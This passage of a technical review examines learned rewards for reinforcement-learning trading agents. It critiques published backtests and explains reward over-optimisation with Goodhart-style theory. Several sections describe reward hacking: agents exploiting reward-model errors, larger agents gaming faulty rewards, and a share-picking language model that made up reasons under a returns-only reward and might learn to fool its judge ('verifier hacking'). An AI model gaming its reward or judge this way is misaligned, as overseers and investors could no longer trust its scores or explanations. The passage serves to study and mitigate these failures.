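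The same experiment suggests that results vary between training runs. If an agent makes the same trades, higher costs cannot reduce its maximum drawdown. Yet on the Nasdaq, the drawdown fell from 6.84% without costs to 4.35% with ordinary costs and 3.53% with short-selling costs as well. The agents must therefore have traded differently, and they did make different numbers of trades (106, 100 and 95). As the paper describes them, neither the agent's inputs nor its reward includes costs that could explain the difference. Either costs entered the training in some other way, or the researchers retrained the agent for each condition and it learned to trade differently each time.

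### Self-rewarding agents on the Dow and the Nasdaq

*A Self-Rewarding Mechanism in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading Strategy Optimization* compares more versions of the reward. Its agent, SRDDQN, receives the higher of the label and the network's prediction as its reward. The paper shares three authors with *R-DDQN*, so their results are not independent. The researchers again trained on data up to 2020 and charged 0.3% per transaction with no slippage, but tested on three years, 2021 to 2023. They report no repeated runs. The best outside baseline on the Dow Jones index was Fire, a deep Q-network agent that trains on several hand-written objectives.

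| Agent on the Dow Jones | Cumulative return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 76.79% | 1.51 | 6.92% |
| Label formula alone | 295.16% | 3.80 | 6.32% |
| Pre-trained reward | 209.35% | 3.25 | 4.21% |
| Self-rewarding | 305.43% | 3.94 | 5.03% |

An agent rewarded directly by the label formula accounts for about 96% of the gap between Fire and SRDDQN. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than learning a reward, such as the agent's network, its inputs or the formula itself. SRDDQN ended with 2.6% more money than the formula agent, while an agent rewarded by a frozen network fitted to the labels ended with 22% less.

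That 2.6% difference is too small to interpret. The agent's annual return and Sharpe ratio imply a volatility of about 15% a year. If the two agents' daily returns had a correlation of 0.9, their final wealth would typically differ by about 11% after three years by chance alone.

The researchers also tried other networks and training schedules on the Dow. Counting each combination once, they report 14 learned rewards for the double Q-learning agent, only three of which beat the formula's 295.16% return. With the three pre-trained rewards, the agent returned 209%, 240% and 276%. Seven of the nine training schedules did worse than the formula, including all those that updated the reward network less often. A designer who picked one of these versions without seeing the test results would probably have done better with the formula.

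Frozen reward networks beat the formula on all six datasets in the earlier paper but lost to it in all three versions here. The earlier paper fitted its networks with cross-entropy, while this one describes fitting by squared error. The test periods also differ, so the cause of the different results isn't clear.

The gap is wider on the Nasdaq, where the researchers compared three label formulas:

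| Label on the Nasdaq | Formula alone | Self-rewarding | Final wealth, self-rewarding ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Max | 816.32% | 1,124.23% | 1.34 |
| Short-term Sharpe ratio | 921.68% | 1,035.83% | 1.11 |
| Return | 421.83% | 646.25% | 1.43 |

Learning the reward raised the return with every label. These are the strongest results for the self-rewarding method, especially because the researchers compared training schedules on the Dow rather than on this index. The abstract compares the method's 1,124% return with 51.87% for Fire, which it calls the next best method, but the same agent reached 922% when trained on the short-term Sharpe formula alone. The choice of formula mattered about as much as learning did, since the agent ended with little more than half as much money under the Return formula as under the short-term Sharpe formula.

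The self-rewarding version also earned more than the formula on the Dow with two other training algorithms. The return rose from 177% to 243% with A2C (advantage actor-critic) and from 251% to 256% with PPO. According to the paper's conclusion, every measure improved for every algorithm, but maximum drawdown rose slightly with both A2C and PPO.

Several of the figures are inconsistent. The conclusion gives SRDDQN's return on the Dow as 436.01%, not 305.43%, and names DQN-Vanilla as the next best method, although Fire did better in the table. The conclusion may rely on results from an earlier draft. If 436.01% came from another run of the same agent, the two runs would differ by more than twelve times SRDDQN's gain over the formula. The table also lists a cumulative return of 4.12% over three years for buying and holding the Dow, but an annual return of 10.55%, which would compound to 35%.

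Both papers test two simple moving-average baselines on the S&P 500, one that bets on reversals and one that follows trends. Each baseline has the same cumulative return, annual return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown in both papers, even though one test lasts two years and the other three. At least one paper's baseline results probably cover a different period from the one stated.

### Five rewards for trading the euro

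In *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bertašius (2025) re-implemented the self-rewarding method and compared it with four other kinds of reward. The agent was a small deep Q-network that traded euros against dollars every 15 minutes. The data ran from January 2022 to May 2025, with the last 30%, about a year, kept for testing. Bertašius trained the agent five times with each reward, using a different seed each time. The table gives the average and standard deviation across seeds for the version of each reward that Bertašius selected.

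| Reward | Sharpe ratio | Gain | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1.141 ± 0.174 | 9.27% | 186 |
| Multi-objective | 0.956 ± 0.279 | 6.58% | 959 |
| Self-rewarding | 0.774 ± 0.227 | 6.26% | 353 |
| Sortino-adjusted | 0.303 ± 0.042 | 2.17% | 273 |
| Imitation | −0.340 ± 0.118 | −3.07% | 53 |

The multi-objective reward is a weighted sum of profit and penalties for risk, costs and drawdown. The Sortino ratio resembles the Sharpe ratio but counts only downside variation as risk.

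Plain profit beat the self-rewarding method by 0.37. That is nearly three standard errors, based on the variation between seeds, so lucky training runs probably don't explain it. The selected self-rewarding network used the Return label, which is very close to plain profit if it measures the gain on the position already held. If so, the first and third rows come close to comparing a formula with a network trained on it. The self-rewarding agents' number of trades also varied widely across seeds, with a mean of 353 and a standard deviation of 589.

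The Sortino-adjusted reward didn't reduce risk. Its maximum drawdown averaged 1,001 on an account of about 10,000, compared with 765 for the profit reward and 396 for the multi-objective reward. By contrast, Ratshikombo and Ghaziasgar (2026) trained agents on UK share data, tested them on other countries' indices, and found that risk-aware rewards improved drawdown control while profit-oriented ones encouraged aggressive trading. Whether a risk penalty works seems to depend on the market, the agent and the exact formula.

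The thesis has serious limits as a test of the self-rewarding method. It used a much smaller network than the original, in a different market and at a much shorter time scale. It also saved the agent after each of 50 training rounds, scored each saved version on the test data and apparently kept the best one, which inflates all the results.

The results may also leave out trading costs. Bertašius describes commissions and a spread between buying and selling prices, but later states that the study excludes transaction costs. If it does, a cost of 0.01% on each full-sized trade would take 9.6% of starting capital from the multi-objective agent, which is more than its entire gain, and only 1.9% from the profit agent.

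### The oracle's feedback on three futures contracts

The imitation reward in the thesis comes from Goluža and colleagues, who subtract the profit of an oracle with perfect foresight from the agent's own profit. In the original study, this reward did better than profit alone:

| Contract | Sharpe ratio with oracle | Sharpe ratio with profit alone | Buying each morning and selling each evening |
|---|---|---|---|
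| Gold | 0.692 | 0.472 | 0.201 |
| S&P 500 | 1.276 | 1.199 | 0.992 |
| Crude oil | −0.476 | −1.713 | −1.086 |

The test covered 388 trading days from October 2022 to March 2024, with a commission of 0.01%. A Sharpe ratio measured over that period has a standard error of about 0.8. If two strategies' returns had a correlation of 0.8, the difference between their Sharpe ratios would have a standard error of about 0.5. The improvements of 0.22 on gold and 0.08 on the S&P 500 are well below that.

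The improvement on crude oil is larger, but both agents lost money there. The oracle version lost 6.5% a year, while the other agent lost 12.8%. The oracle version's volatility was also nearly twice as high, which brings a negative Sharpe ratio closer to zero. If it had lost 6.5% at the other agent's volatility, its ratio would have been −0.88.

On the S&P 500, the agent trained with the oracle's feedback held each position for an average of 384 minutes, compared with 180 for the agent trained on profit alone. The longest possible holding time was 386 minutes, so the agent had learned to buy in the morning and hold until the evening. It did this on about half the days and stayed out of the market on the rest. Its annual return was 11.0%, compared with 10.3% for buying in the morning and holding until the evening every day.

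The contrast with the thesis is striking because subtracting the oracle's profit can't change which policy is best for a price taker. In theory, the thesis's imitation agent had the same goal as its profit agent, so the imitation agent's loss must come from the training or from how the thesis implemented the reward. The imitation agent traded only 53 times on average, and 48 of those trades were short, although the original oracle and agent never sold short.

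### What would make the backtests trustworthy

A backtest, which tries a strategy on past prices, can mislead because of luck in training, an unusual test period, the use of information from the future, unrealistic prices, or repeated attempts until one gives a good result. The four studies guard against different problems.

| Safeguard | *R-DDQN* | Self-rewarding paper | Bertašius | Goluža and colleagues |
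|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs with different seeds | None reported | None reported | Five | None reported |
| Test period | One, two years | One, three years | One, about a year | Six in a row, 18 months in all |
| Choices made without test data | Not the agent's network | Unclear | Apparently not | Yes, on validation data |
| Inputs scaled with training data only | Unclear | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
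| Weekly prices free of later days | Not stated | Not stated | Not used | Not used |
| Slippage | Assumed to be zero | Assumed to be zero | Unclear | Partly covered |
| Correction for many trials | No | No | No | No |

In the thesis, the self-rewarding agent's gain varied between random seeds by about a third of its average. If SRDDQN's return on the Dow varied in the same proportion, its standard deviation would be nearly 100 percentage points, ten times its lead over the formula. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026), which switches parts of a hand-written reward on and off, uses one fixed seed and acknowledges that this leaves out the uncertainty between seeds.

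More seeds don't make up for a short test period, since all five agents in the thesis traded through the same year. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 1.0 for a single year. Testing in several periods also shows whether an agent's success depends on one kind of market. Goluža and colleagues retrained their agent for each of six successive three-month tests, which is closest to how an investor would use the agent.

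Like the scaling of prices, the weekly prices used in both 2024 papers could leak future information into the agent's inputs. A downloaded file of weekly prices usually has one row per week, with that week's high, low and closing price. If the agent's inputs for a Tuesday include that week's row, they contain Friday's close. Building the row from only Monday's and Tuesday's prices avoids this. The papers don't state which method they used, so a leak is possible but not established. Anyone with the code could check for one by deleting all prices after a given test day, rebuilding that day's inputs and looking for any difference from the originals.

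Goluža and colleagues partly allow for slippage by filling each order at the next minute's opening price, so their agent can't trade at a price it has already used to make its decision. In both 2024 papers, the agents trade indices as if they were shares, although an investor would have to use a fund or a futures contract. On the Hang Seng, the reward-network agent made 19 more trades than the formula agent, so slippage of 0.2% per trade, which would be high for a liquid index fund, would eliminate its 4% advantage.

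The last problem is the number of attempts. If a researcher tests many worthless strategies and reports the best, the result will look good by chance. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. Their method starts with the Sharpe ratio to expect from the best of $N$ independent strategies without skill:

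$$SR_0 \approx \sigma\left[0.423\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + 0.577\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{eN}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution. For normally distributed returns over $Y$ years, the deflated Sharpe ratio is then approximately

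$$DSR \approx \Phi\big((SR - SR_0)\sqrt{Y}\big),$$

where $SR$ is the reported annual ratio. The result is a probability, and values near 1 mean that luck and selection are unlikely to explain the record.

The profit agent in the thesis had a Sharpe ratio of 1.141 over about one year. If it had been the only strategy tried, $SR_0$ would be zero and the deflated ratio would be $\Phi(1.141) = 0.87$. But in each run, the agent was apparently chosen from 50 saved versions. If these count as only five independent trials because they resemble one another, and $\sigma = 1$ for a one-year test, then $SR_0$ is 1.19 and the deflated ratio is $\Phi(-0.05) = 0.48$. With 50 independent trials, the deflated ratio would be 0.13. Even assuming only five trials, the best result in the thesis is about what the best of five worthless strategies would be expected to achieve by luck.

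In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu (2013) proposed a similar "haircut" for reported Sharpe ratios and a minimum profit that a strategy must reach to count as significant.

The same correction hardly changes the results of the 2024 papers. Over three years, the Sharpe ratio of a strategy without skill has a standard error of about 0.58, so the best of 14 such strategies would have a ratio of about 1.0 on average. SRDDQN's ratio on the Dow was 3.94, and it would take more than ten billion independent attempts to expect a ratio that high by chance. Either these agents forecast prices remarkably well or something in the backtest systematically favours them. The formula agent had a ratio of 3.80 in the same test, so either explanation would apply almost equally to an agent without a learned reward.

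## How an agent exploits errors in a learned reward

A reward network can mislead the agent trained on it even when the network's errors average zero. The agent looks for actions with a high predicted reward, which can be high because the action is good or because the network overestimates its reward. As the agent searches more, it finds more of these overestimated actions.

### Choosing the highest estimate

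When an agent picks the action with the highest output from a reward network, that output tends to be too high, because of the same bias that makes Q-learning overestimate future rewards. If buying, holding and selling are equally good and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the highest of the three estimates is too high by an average of $0.85\sigma$. In the earlier example of a price pattern that occurs on 100 days, $\sigma$ is about 0.1 percentage points, so the chosen action looks about 0.085 percentage points better than it is, which is more than many shares gain on an average day.

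The overestimate grows with the number of options:

| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the chosen one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 500 | 3.04 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options $n$, approaching $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations when $n$ is large. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) builds on this standard result.

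An agent that can be long, flat or short in each of 30 shares has $3^{30}$ portfolios to choose from, about 200 trillion. Their errors aren't independent, because many portfolios share the same positions, so the table doesn't apply directly. But suppose the reward for a portfolio is the sum of the rewards for its 30 positions. The agent picks the highest estimate for each share, and the overestimates add up to $30 \times 0.846\sigma = 25.4\sigma$. For a portfolio chosen at random, the errors partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{30}\,\sigma = 5.5\sigma$. The estimated reward for the agent's portfolio is therefore 4.6 of these standard deviations too high, because diversification doesn't cancel errors that the agent has selected.

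Real options differ in quality, so the search also finds some good ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the split between quality and luck. Let the true reward $X$ and the error $Z$ be independent and normally distributed, both with a mean of zero. An action with an estimated reward of $\hat{x}$ has an expected true reward of

$$E[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)} .$$

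If the standard deviation is 0.05 percentage points for true rewards across trades and 0.1 for the errors, the fraction of the estimated reward earned on average is $0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2$. A trade with an estimated reward of 0.2% therefore earns 0.04% on average. Higher estimates still mean better trades, so this sort of error can't by itself make a stronger search harmful before costs, but it can once costs are included. If buying and selling costs 0.1% in total, the same trade has an estimated net gain of 0.1% but loses 0.06% on average.

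Shrinking the network's estimates could avoid the problem. Aouad and colleagues show that when the reward model outputs the expected true reward given all the data, any policy's average score equals its average true reward. In the example, such a network would output 0.04% and the agent wouldn't trade. But shrinking the estimates by the right amount requires knowing how much true rewards vary between trades, and nobody knows that with much confidence in a market.

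### How far the price-taker assumption helps

This research may apply less to trading, because many known cases of exploitation involve an agent that reaches situations its reward model never saw. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from selecting for noise in the learned reward, and they expect it to be the main reason heavy optimisation makes results worse. A price taker can't bring about such situations when the reward network's only inputs are prices and volumes, as in both 2024 papers. The label formula also covers all three actions every day, so no action is missing from the data.

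That puts a limit on the damage. Write $f$ for the network's reward, $R$ for the expected label and $e = f - R$ for the error. Let $a^*$ be the best action by the labels and $a_f$ the network's favourite. Since $f(a_f) \ge f(a^*)$,

$$R(a^*) - R(a_f) \;\le\; |e(a^*)| + |e(a_f)| \;\le\; 3\,\bar{e},$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average size of the error over the three actions. With an average error of 0.1 points, the agent gives up at most 0.3 points a day on the days where someone measured the error. This is a real guarantee but a loose one, since 0.3 points is six times the daily gain of a share that rises 0.05% a day.

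With $n$ actions the 3 becomes $n$, and the guarantee soon becomes worthless. Suppose a network is right about 999 portfolios and overrates one bad portfolio by 5 points. Its average error is only 0.005 points, but an agent trained on it could choose the bad portfolio every day. Low training error is a poor guide to behaviour when the agent can concentrate on actions that are very rare in the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved a related result in 2023 for rewards learned from comparisons. As Aouad and colleagues describe it, a policy trained on the fitted reward can fail, while one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the relevant choices.

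The objection is also weaker when the network's inputs include something the agent controls, such as its position, cash or borrowing. If the training accounts never borrowed, the agent can still borrow up to the broker's limit, and the network's output for an account that borrows is extrapolation. A large trader also has some control over prices, and an agent that gives written reasons for its trades controls all the text that a judge of those reasons will read.

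### Errors with heavy tails

A common safeguard is to penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy, one whose behaviour the designer already accepts. In the form that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for language models, training maximises

$$E_{\pi}[r] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ measures how far the distribution $P$ is from $Q$, in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty.

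Whether the penalty works depends on how often extreme errors occur, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. The paper proves that if the reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy leaves almost all behaviour unchanged but makes a few extreme outcomes slightly more likely.

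Take an invented reward that exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1. A new policy raises that probability to $1/t$ and otherwise behaves as before:

| Threshold $t$ | Chance of exceeding it, before | After | Divergence (nats) | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.37 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.08 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000001% | 0.1% | 0.013 | 1.50 |

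The gain in average reward stays about the same while the KL divergence needed to achieve it falls towards zero. With a normal reward distribution of the same variance, raising the average by 1.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 1.5 nats. If the extreme rewards are errors, the agent receives them without any benefit to the investor.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty instead raises true value without limit, provided that true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. This result can fail without independence. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the error averages zero and has light tails but occurs only in options of middling value, so the highest scores all belong to those options. Something similar could happen with small, volatile shares if their labels are the noisiest and their average returns are unremarkable.

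Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores that two language reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They warn that the theorem shows which policies exist, not which ones training will find. Market returns, by contrast, are known to be heavy-tailed, and a network fitted to them by squared error picks up errors from single days. If a pattern occurs on 100 days and one of them brings a 15% jump, that day adds 0.15 percentage points to the estimated reward for buying. Among many patterns, the agent will favour those with such a day in their history.

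Capping the rewards is the obvious fix, but Kwa and colleagues use a stock-trading agent to illustrate a drawback. Once huge gains and losses are clipped to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to take their full size into account. The softmax step in *R-DDQN* has much the same drawback.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues used language models to measure how quickly a learned reward stops being useful. Human ratings cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

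They used two methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and is back at zero by 16 nats. The researchers guessed the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data made the decline smaller.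 With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

An agent that chooses between three actions can cover only a small part of such a curve, because its policy can diverge from uniform random choice by at most $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ nats per decision. The largest best-of-$n$ test reached about 10 nats. An agent that chooses one of three positions in each of 30 shares can diverge by up to 33 nats per decision.

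The 2024 trading papers have the same structure as this experiment, with the label formula serving as the gold model. A designer can therefore draw both curves with almost no extra work, by scoring the agent's trades with the network and with the formula after each round of training. A growing gap between the curves would mean that the agent is learning the network's mistakes.

Later work mostly supports the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length, which reward models tend to overvalue, didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

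The main revision concerns data, where Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model in which options have independent, normally distributed rewards. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}} .$$

The test of how the gain depends on the amount of data used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. These gains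 are also measured at the best stopping point, which can't be found without the gold score.

The rule suggests that the distance an agent is allowed to move from its reference policy should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. It comes from comparisons between texts, so it can't be used to calculate a specific limit for price histories. Still, a designer who adds ten more years of prices and then searches a thousand times as many portfolios has probably made the exploitation of reward errors worse.

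### Do more capable agents exploit more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied hand-written rewards rather than learned ones. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game) and trained agents of different sizes on them. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the agent passed a certain size.

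In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the faulty reward was for high average speed. Smaller agents learned to merge a car onto the highway with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp permanently, which kept the other cars moving fast but left its passengers stuck. Training time and finer control also mattered. In the video game, longer training first helped and then hurt. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the faulty reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true one. A trading agent gets finer control when it can choose fractional positions instead of only a full position or none.

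Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size, though they compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both policies reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The findings are compatible if the number of behaviours searched matters more than the size of the network, since large and small models draw the same number of answers in best-of-$n$ sampling.

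Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that a reward reduces a complicated goal to one number, so good and bad behaviour can earn the same score, and that more capable models get better at finding shortcuts to a high score. They expect exploitation to progress from surface features, such as longer answers, to manipulating the judge or the test itself. They call this progression a hypothesis, and it concerns language models. A small network that outputs buy, hold or sell has no judge to manipulate, but some newer trading agents do.

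### Trade-R1: a language model that picks shares

In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to choose shares from a daily digest of financial news and market data. The model writes out its reasoning and then names a few shares. Each digest comes with one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for dividends or companies in recovery. The market reward $r$ is the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus that of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, after trading costs of 0.15% each way.

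For each digest, the training method samples eight answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Even if all eight portfolios are equally good, the luckiest will score about 1.4 standard deviations above average, and the model will learn from that luck. Sun and colleagues argue that a model trained on returns alone memorises shares that did well in the training period and makes up reasons for choosing them.

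Their remedy is to add a second language model as a judge. A search step first picks out the passages of the digest that mention the chosen shares, which cuts the text from about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) to 10,000. The judge then scores three things: whether the passages support the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the passages support the decision. The average of these is $s$, between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues combine it with the market reward in two ways:

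$$\text{Fixed: } r + 2s \qquad\qquad \text{Coupled: } \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r > 0,\\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r \le 0.\end{cases}$$

In the fixed version, good reasoning earns the same reward whatever the market does. In the coupled version, a gain of 4 scores 6 with perfect reasoning and 2 with none, while a loss of 4 scores −4 with perfect reasoning and −8 with none. Multiplying $r$ by $s$ instead would let an agent shrink the penalty for a loss by reasoning poorly. When Sun and colleagues tried this, the judge's score fell from 0.711 on profitable choices to 0.578 on losing ones. With the coupled version, it stayed at 0.966 on losing choices.

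All training used Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025. The tests covered July to October 2025, in China and in the United States, with five random seeds:

| Training reward | Return, China | Judge's score, China | Return, US | Judge's score, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 0.897 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 0.774 |
| Market return only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 0.437 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 0.659 |
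| Fixed | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 0.956 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 0.758 |
| Coupled | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 0.974 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 0.777 |

Training on market return alone increased the return, but it also halved the judge's score in China and raised the rate of hallucination (unsupported claims) from 1.9% to 22.5%. This does no visible harm to an investor who only wants profit, but it does harm one who reads the explanations before investing, because they no longer show why the model chose the shares.

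Adding the judge fixed the explanations but hardly changed the profits. In China, the coupled reward and the market reward produced almost the same return. Sun and colleagues emphasise that the coupled version transferred best to the US, where it earned more than the other two trained versions. But its lead of 2.7 points over market-only training is about 1.4 standard errors, and the original model earned more there than all three. On this evidence, a year of training on Chinese returns made the model no better at choosing American shares and possibly worse.

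The coupled formula also has a flaw of its own, which is that it can reward volatility. A share that is equally likely to beat the index by 4 points or trail it by 4 has an expected score of $4(s - 0.75)$, which is positive whenever the judge's score, $s$, is above 0.75. At 0.974 the expected score is 0.9, even though the bet offers the investor no expected gain over the index, so training can push a model that has learned to satisfy the judge towards volatile shares. In China, the largest fall in value was 12.0% with the coupled formula, compared with 9.8% for the original model. But it was also 12.0% with the fixed reward, which doesn't have this flaw, so something else may explain the increase.

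How the judge read the digest mattered more than how its score entered the reward. When it read the full text instead of selected passages, the coupled version's return in China fell from 37.8% to 26.5%, below the original model's.

A high score from the judge is also weak evidence of sound reasoning, because the training rewarded that score. The model could have learned to reason well or to write what this judge scores highly. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step to save computation, and they leave open whether longer training would teach the model subtle ways around the judge, which they call "verifier hacking". They also note that the four months of data, when Chinese shares rose by 18%, don't include a full market cycle.

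### Remedies and their limits

The oldest remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals of this type. One way is to penalise the agent for moving away from a reference policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked no better than stopping training early, because the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

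For a price taker, the penalty restrains the agent least where the reward error is largest. Suppose the reference policy picks each of the three actions a third of the time, and $\tau = 1$. The best policy under the penalty then chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$. On an ordinary day, the network correctly rates buying at 0.1 and the other actions at 0, and the agent buys with a probability of 36%, barely more than the reference policy. On another day, an error puts the reward for buying at 20, and the agent is almost certain to buy. Any penalty weak enough to let the agent act on the small, correct reward also lets it act on the large error. The agent can't make such days more common, so its proxy reward can't grow without limit, as it can in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

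An ensemble replaces one reward network with several and uses their average, or a lower value when they disagree. The self-rewarding method does the opposite and takes the higher reward. If five networks had independent errors, averaging them would cut the overestimate for three equal actions from $0.85\sigma$ to $0.38\sigma$. But networks trained on the same price history learn from the same lucky days, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the average still has an error of $\sigma\sqrt{0.8 + 0.2/5} = 0.92\sigma$, and the overestimate only falls to $0.78\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues cite a similar finding for language models, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

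The designer can also refit the reward model as the agent changes, an approach that reward repair with human feedback builds on. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model $k$ times during training raises the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$. Refitting counteracts errors on inputs unlike the reward model's training data, but it does not affect the selection of noise. It would achieve little with formula labels, since the formula has already labelled every action on every day.

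Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes to count uncertain rewards for less. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and collects several ratings of the reward, with standard deviation $\sigma_h$. It then picks the action with the highest

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)} ,$$

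where $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the discount. Singha tested this on a grid where the agent should walk to a goal worth 10 points but can collect 4 points again and again by standing on a trap. On the largest grid, a standard deep Q-network visited the traps 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, and the discounted agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%.

It isn't clear that the discounted agent completed the task, though. It averaged 1.2 points per episode, although its 2.7 trap visits alone would have been worth about 11 points and reaching the goal another 10. It seems to have avoided the traps without often reaching the goal. The raters were also simulated by adding variation to the reward.

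The formula can misrank actions in trading, where values are often negative. Dividing a negative value by a number larger than 1 brings it closer to zero, so uncertainty makes a bad trade look better. An action with a value of −1 and no uncertainty keeps its score, while one with a value of −2 and a divisor of 3 scores −0.67 and is chosen instead. This matters when every choice is bad, such as when an agent holds a falling share that is expensive to sell. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty avoids the problem, although Singha prefers division because it makes learning more stable.

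Singha states that the method assumes the size of the reward's error is bounded by a quantity that rises with uncertainty. Errors from limited data may meet this assumption, but errors in a label formula don't, because the formula gives the same answer every time. If the labels omit commission, five networks trained on them will all omit it too. Their predictions will agree, so the discount for uncertainty will barely reduce the reward for an unprofitable trade.

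## Learned rewards when the market regime changes

The agents in the 2024 papers learned from prices up to the end of 2020 and then traded in later years. A reward network that fits its labels well in one period may fit them badly in the next, depending on what has changed. The market may enter new states (a change in $P(s)$), the same states may lead to different prices (a change in $P(R \mid s,a)$), or the investor's true objective may change.

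| What changes | Label formula | Frozen reward network | Updated reward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states that occur | Measures the same thing as before | Reliable only near its training data | Recovers once it has enough labels from the new states |
| What follows a given state | Measures the same thing as before | Gives the old regime's reward | Recovers after a delay |
| What the investor wants | Wrong until someone rewrites it | Wrong | Wrong as long as the labels come from the old formula |

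### Unfamiliar states

Suppose a share traded between 50 and 100 during training and now trades at 150. The label formulas use percentage changes, so a rise from 150 to 153 counts the same as one from 50 to 51. A reward network that takes price levels as inputs has to extrapolate, and its output may be arbitrary even if the same patterns still predict the same percentage changes. Percentage inputs would solve this, but the network would still have to extrapolate in a crisis with larger daily moves than any in its training data.

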